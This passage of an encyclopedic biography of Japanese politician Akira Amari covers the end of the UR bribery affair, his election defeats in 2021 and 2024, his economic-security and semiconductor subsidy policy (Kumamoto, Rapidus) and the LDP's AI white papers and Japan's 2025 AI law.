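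In July 2016 a Tokyo committee approved the decision not to charge Amari, which ended the criminal case against him. But it called the decision not to charge the two former secretaries unjust, so prosecutors had to reconsider. On 16 August they again declined to charge either man, and nobody in Amari's office ever stood trial. The Kanagawa Shimbun, a local daily, reported that Amari had returned to the Diet on 1 August, for the first time since his resignation, and apologized again.

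The compensation dispute outlasted the criminal case. In July 2017 UR made a final offer of another ¥110 million, against the roughly ¥290 million that Satsuma Kogyo wanted. UR asked a court to rule that it owed no more than its offer, and lost. Satsuma Kogyo accepted the ¥110 million in March 2021, but UR then refused to pay because a third party had registered a claim to the land. When Friday Digital visited, weeds covered the unfinished stretch of what had become known as the "Amari Road".

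### Five weeks as LDP Secretary-General

Amari kept his seat in the 2017 general election. He regained power through party posts, running the LDP's administrative reform headquarters from 2017, its election strategy committee from 2018 and, most importantly, its tax commission from 2019.

Amari owed his next promotion to the party leadership contest of September 2021, in which he backed Fumio Kishida. Kishida beat the better-known Taro Kono in a run-off. Kishida's own faction was fairly small, so he needed the goodwill of two former prime ministers, Abe and Taro Aso. Amari had been close to Abe for years and belonged to Aso's faction. On 1 October Kishida made him Secretary-General, in charge of the party's money, elections and appointments.

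The appointment immediately revived the UR affair. The Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, formed a team to investigate it and demanded that Amari explain himself in the Diet. He cited the outcome of the criminal case in his defence. That was a fair answer to the accusation of a crime, but it did not address the remarks in UR's notes or the committee's view of his secretaries.

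Amari had little time to do anything as LDP Secretary-General except fight an election. Kishida dissolved the House on 14 October, and the country voted on 31 October. The LDP won 261 of the 465 seats, fewer than before but still a comfortable majority. Amari lost his own district, the first serving Secretary-General of the party to do so since single-seat districts began.

| Kanagawa 13th, 31 October 2021 | Votes | Share |
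|---|---|---|
| Hideshi Futori (Constitutional Democratic Party) | 130,124 | 51.1% |
| Akira Amari (LDP) | 124,595 | 48.9% |

Amari lost by 5,529 votes, so he would have won if 2,765 of Futori's voters had chosen him instead. The affair had returned to the news only weeks earlier and may well have decided so close a race. But Amari had won the same district in 2017, when the affair was more recent. The opposition vote was divided that year, whereas in 2021 Futori was his only opponent. Both explanations are plausible, and the vote totals are not enough to tell which is right.

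Amari stayed in the House because he had run both in his district and on the LDP's Southern Kanto list. His vote was 95.8 percent of Futori's, which ranked him high enough among the LDP's defeated candidates in the region to take a list seat. He was 72, and the LDP does not normally put anyone aged 73 or over on its regional lists. No rule required him to resign as Secretary-General, but after losing his district he would have had little authority over other candidates. He offered his resignation to Kishida, and Toshimitsu Motegi replaced him on 4 November.

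### The 2024 defeat and after

Redistricting in 2022 gave Kanagawa two more single-seat districts, and Amari moved to one of them, the 20th, for the general election of 27 October 2024. Several LDP factions had failed to report income from fundraising parties, which hurt the party's candidates, and the LDP and Komeito lost their combined majority.

Amari lost to Sayuri Otsuka of the Constitutional Democratic Party, who had campaigned for more support for childcare and nursing care, according to The Japan Times. In 2021 a list seat had kept him in the House after an embarrassing district defeat, but this time he was 75, two years over his party's age limit for the list, and could stand only in the district. The loss ended his nearly 41 years in the House, where the semiconductor industry lost one of its main advocates.

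He did not return to the House at the next general election, in February 2026, when he was 76.

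## Economic security, semiconductors and artificial intelligence

Amari did much of his work on technology policy after 2016, when he was no longer a minister. He worked through party bodies, whose power over the government varied widely.

| Post | Term | What it let him do |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the administrative reform headquarters | 2017–2018 | Propose changes to how ministries were organized |
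| Chairman of the election strategy committee | 2018–2019 | Help choose candidates and plan campaigns |
| Chairman of the tax commission | 2019–2021 | Largely settle each year's tax changes |
| Chair of the party's economic security group | From 2020 | Draft party policy and propose laws |
| Chairman of the semiconductor lawmakers' league | 2021–2024 | Press ministers and officials for chip subsidies |

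The tax commission gave Amari the most direct power. Its December 2019 package, the first under his chairmanship, included tax breaks for companies that built secure 5G mobile networks or invested in start-ups. Tax breaks reduce state revenue but don't count as spending, so the commission could help an industry without competing for a share of the budget.

### Strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability

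The economic security group, formally the Headquarters for the Creation of a New International Order, belonged to the Policy Research Council. Under Amari, it produced a December 2020 paper that called for a national economic security strategy and a May 2021 interim report that contributed to the government's annual economic policy guidelines. Amari explained both proposals in the July–August 2021 issue of *Diplomacy* (外交), a Foreign Ministry journal.

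The proposals rest on two ideas, strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. Amari defined the first as keeping daily life and the economy running normally in any circumstances, without depending too much on other countries. The second meant increasing the number of fields in which the world's industries cannot do without Japan. He said more bluntly that Japan should remove its own chokepoints and get hold of other countries'.

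Amari's main example of economic pressure was China's effective halt to rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, after a clash near the Senkaku Islands. He thought the pandemic had shown that dependence on foreign suppliers could be dangerous even for cheap goods. Japan had bought most of its medical masks and gloves abroad because they cost less there, and its hospitals came close to collapse when supplies stopped. The May 2021 report therefore named five strategic sectors, which Amari refused to rank: information and communications, energy, transport and shipping, finance, and medicine.

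Amari accepted that Japan could not make everything itself and wanted supply chains that ran through countries with similar values. He admitted that this would cost companies money at first but expected steadier costs in the long run, though he gave no estimate of either effect.

Amari considered indispensability a harder goal than autonomy. A country can find its weak points through careful research, but to become indispensable it must spot promising technologies early and stay ahead. He hoped that a new government database of university research and a ¥10 trillion university fund would help, and he wanted tighter security for the research they supported. He did not address the tension between the two goals. If Japan's customers also pursue autonomy, they will look for ways to avoid depending on Japan.

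Amari said with pride that he was the first Japanese politician to argue for economic security, citing a 2018 speech at the Brookings Institution in Washington. His interest in the subject predated the speech, as the J-Power order shows.

### The Economic Security Promotion Act

In the interview, Amari said he was aiming for a comprehensive economic security law in the 2022 Diet session. Kishida created a ministerial post for economic security in October 2021 and gave it to Takayuki Kobayashi, who had worked under Amari on the party's proposals. The Diet passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022.

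The Act has four main parts. It lets the government subsidize supplies of critical products and examine important equipment before infrastructure companies install it, both of which serve autonomy. It also supports research on advanced technologies and keeps some sensitive patent applications secret, which fits the aim of indispensability.

The Act matches the proposals closely but not completely. Amari had described a law of basic principles to guide ministries in revising their own industry laws, whereas the Act created new powers that apply across industries. The 14 industries first covered by the equipment checks did not include medicine, one of his five sectors, although antibiotics were among the first products eligible for supply subsidies.

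Chips were on the same list, and by December 2024 the government had approved 23 chip-related projects under the Act, with subsidies of up to about ¥418.5 billion, according to METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025). The projects ranged from microcontrollers and silicon wafers to the recycling of neon gas, which chipmakers use in their lasers.

### The Science Council dispute

Amari's concern about technology leaking abroad also led him to make a mistaken and damaging claim. In August 2020 he wrote in his newsletter, "Kokkai Report", that the Science Council of Japan, a state-funded body that represents the country's scientists, was actively cooperating with China's Thousand Talents programme, which recruits researchers from abroad. He contrasted this alleged cooperation with the council's opposition to research funded by the Defence Ministry.

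The remark spread widely that October, when Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six scholars the council had nominated. The council had signed a memorandum with a Chinese scientific association in 2015, but it concerned academic exchange, not recruitment. Amari then changed his text to say that the council appeared to be cooperating indirectly. The weaker wording still implied a link for which he had offered no good evidence.

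### The chip league and the Kumamoto plants

In May 2021 Amari became chairman of a new LDP lawmakers' league for semiconductors, with Yoshihiro Seki as secretary general. Such leagues have no formal power, but this one had Abe and Aso as senior advisers, and Amari also ran the party's tax commission.

An amendment to the 5G promotion law took effect in March 2022, allowing the government to subsidize advanced chip plants. Four successive extra budgets provided ¥617 billion, ¥450 billion, ¥632.2 billion and ¥471.4 billion for this scheme, about ¥2.2 trillion in all. Companies that take the money must keep producing for at least ten years.

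More than half of that sum went to JASM, a joint venture of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC with Sony, Denso and Toyota, for two plants in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. The table gives METI's figures as of September 2025. Chip generations are measured in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space.

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | June 2022 | February 2024 |
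| Maximum subsidy | ¥476 billion | ¥732 billion |
| Subsidized chips | 12 to 28 nm | 6 and 12 nm |
| Subsidized capacity per month | 55,000 wafers | 48,000 wafers |
| Total investment | $8.6 billion | $13.9 billion |
| First shipments | December 2024 | Planned for late 2027 |

Bloomberg (2024) called Amari and Seki key architects of the wider campaign, which had secured roughly ¥4 trillion for chip factories by the time Amari lost his seat. But METI designed and ran the subsidy schemes, and Amari's part in bringing TSMC to Japan is unclear. The pandemic chip shortage and American pressure on China would have given any Japanese government reasons to spend. Amari's league probably made the subsidies larger and easier to get through the party, but the size of its effect is unknown.

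### Rapidus

Rapidus is a state-backed Japanese company, founded in 2022, that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips. It plans to manufacture chips that other companies design, as TSMC does. The government had promised it up to ¥920 billion by the time Amari left the Diet, and in March 2025 METI approved up to ¥802.5 billion more.

Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM in Albany, New York. It started a pilot line at Chitose, in Hokkaido, in April 2025 and announced that July that the line had produced working 2-nanometre transistors. Making a working transistor is much easier than running a profitable factory, which must put billions of them on each chip with few defects. In September 2025 METI listed the remaining problems as raising private money, moving from development to mass production, and finding customers. As of late 2026, Rapidus had yet to face its main commercial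 test, mass production, which it was aiming to start in 2027.

### The case for public money

Amari told *Diplomacy* that the economy, society and the state would all come to run on data, and that chips were the basic technology for this. He said Japan therefore could not allow all the main products to be foreign. Japan made only about 9 percent of the world's chips, but led the market in many of the machines and materials used to make them. He argued that it needed chip plants at home to keep that lead.

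In *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance* (2025), Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo, applies Amari's ideas of autonomy and indispensability to the Kumamoto and Rapidus projects. He explains that Kumamoto serves autonomy. Chip shortages around the time of the pandemic had stopped production of cars, water heaters and contactless cards, so the government wanted plants in Japan, whoever owned them. Rapidus is a bid for indispensability, because few companies can make the advanced chips that AI needs and demand may exceed what they can supply.

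The argument for Kumamoto is the stronger of the two. The first plant uses proven technology, has customers among its shareholders and is already producing. A plant in Kumamoto is also less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan than one in Taiwan, though it does not make Japan self-sufficient, because TSMC controls the technology.

Rapidus would make Japan indispensable only if customers could not easily go elsewhere. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) lists TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the companies able to make the most advanced chips on a commercial scale. A fourth supplier would be useful to customers worried about Taiwan, but it would give Japan a weaker position than the one it already holds in some materials and machines. Japanese makers of those products may not need Rapidus, because they already sell to chipmakers worldwide.

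### The critics' case

Cost is the most common objection. When Amari lost his seat, Bloomberg reported growing concern about the amount of taxpayers' money going to chips. Private investors had shown little interest in Rapidus. In March 2025, Suzuki reported that the company's eight corporate shareholders had invested ¥7.3 billion, less than one percent of the ¥920 billion in subsidies. Three large banks and the state-owned Development Bank of Japan planned to add ¥25 billion. Suzuki supports the strategy but doubted that this would be enough to sustain Rapidus until it made a profit.

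The technical risk is also high. Japan's most advanced plants made 40-nanometre chips before TSMC arrived, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations at once. It also needs skilled workers at a time when Taiwan and the United States are short of them.

Both sides can cite Japan's history. Japanese companies held about half the world chip market in the late 1980s and less than a tenth by the 2020s. Suzuki blames the decline on companies that kept design and manufacturing together inside large electronics groups, while TSMC specialized in manufacturing for others and could invest more. JASM and Rapidus both follow TSMC's model, so Japan has corrected that mistake.

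Government help has a mixed record, however. In the 1970s the state and the big electronics firms ran a joint research programme, which received about $150 million in public money and produced important advances in chipmaking. Negrine and colleagues note that scholars still dispute how much it contributed to Japan's success, and that companies kept their best people out of such projects. They recommend tying support to performance. Seki, by contrast, told reporters in November 2024 that with Rapidus, "We have to make it succeed and win no matter what." If the government follows that policy, it will find it hard to stop paying even if the company fails.

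Some of Amari's remarks also support a more cautious approach. In 2021 he warned that a leading chip company could disappear within a few years, and that stacking chips in layers might replace shrinking circuits as the main way to improve performance. He added that even an excellent product was pointless without demand. Rapidus also plans to work on stacking, which reduces the risk from that shift, but METI's search for customers suggests that the risk of weak demand is real.

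### Amari on data, surveillance and AI

As economic revitalization minister, Amari had overseen growth strategies that promoted AI mainly as an answer to Japan's labour shortage. By 2021 he was also worried about how governments could misuse digital technology. He told *Diplomacy* that connected "smart" cities would improve transport, education, medicine and energy, but could also create a surveillance society. He said the principle was the same whether a state watched ten people or a billion, and that some country might try to do it across borders. He wanted new rules to protect freedom, privacy and business information. He also feared that someone could hide malicious software in chips, affecting everything from private companies to the armed forces.

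The interview never mentions AI by name, although much of what Amari describes depends on it. He was concerned about hostile or repressive states, not about AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. There is no known statement by Amari on generative AI, its regulation or AI safety, but he may have discussed these topics in "Kokkai Report", where he commented on a wide range of subjects.

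### Who led the LDP's AI work

Other politicians led the party's work on AI. Takuya Hirai headed its Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, and Masaaki Taira chaired the AI project team within it, according to an LDP notice reposted in nishio's *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy* (2023). Taira's team wrote the party's AI white papers of 2023 and 2024. There is no sign that Amari had a role in either. The closest link is indirect. In *The AI White Paper* (2023), the Liberal Democratic Party called for more support for advanced chips to secure the computing power that AI needs, and Amari's league was already campaigning for such support.

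The 2023 paper called for a national AI strategy with a central body to direct it, more computing power and Japanese-language data, and rapid adoption of AI by the government. It also asked the government to consider laws on serious human rights violations, national security, and interference with democracy. A year later, 自由民主党's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) set the goal of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. It mainly recommended voluntary guidelines, but also proposed minimal legal duties for developers of extremely high-risk models. It cited experts' warnings that humans might lose control of a future AI with general abilities, and called for more staff and money for Japan's new AI Safety Institute.

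The Diet passed an AI law in May 2025. The bill drew on a February report by the government's expert panel, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), so the white papers influenced the bill but were not a draft of it. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister that includes every minister, and requires a national AI plan, much as the 2023 paper had proposed. It left out the binding duties for the riskiest models that the 2024 paper recommended, and has no penalties. These omissions fit poorly with one of the government's reasons for the law. 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要* cites a survey in which 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13 percent thought existing rules made it safe to use. In a resolution attached to the bill, the upper house asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems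 act in line with human values and aims.

The party continued this work without Amari. In December 2025, an LDP subcommittee urged the government to strengthen the AI Safety Institute enough that developers worldwide would ask it to test their most advanced models before release.

### The ¥10 trillion pledge

On 11 November 2024, two weeks after Amari's defeat, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba promised more than ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Eight days later the chip league had a new chairman, Daishiro Yamagiwa, according to Bloomberg's *Japan's LDP Names Former Minister Yamagiwa as Chip Czar*. Yamagiwa had held Amari's old post of economic revitalization minister but resigned in 2022 over alleged ties to the Unification Church. Seki, who had kept his seat, stayed on as secretary general.

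About ¥6 trillion of the pledge was for developing next-generation chips and producing power chips, which control electric current. The other ¥4 trillion or more would be investments and loan guarantees. The state can recover that money if the companies succeed, but it shares the losses if they fail. A draft of the plan relied on special bonds, transfers between government accounts, unspent money from existing funds and the sale of state-owned bank shares. These methods reduced the need for new taxes but still used money the state could have spent on something else.

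METI expected the programme to attract more than ¥50 trillion in public and private investment over ten years and to produce about ¥160 trillion in economic effects. It reached these figures by scaling up the estimated effects of projects it had already subsidized, so they depend on later projects doing as well as the earlier ones. The LDP and Komeito lacked a majority and needed opposition votes to pass the law authorizing the new funding. The Diet passed it in April 2025.
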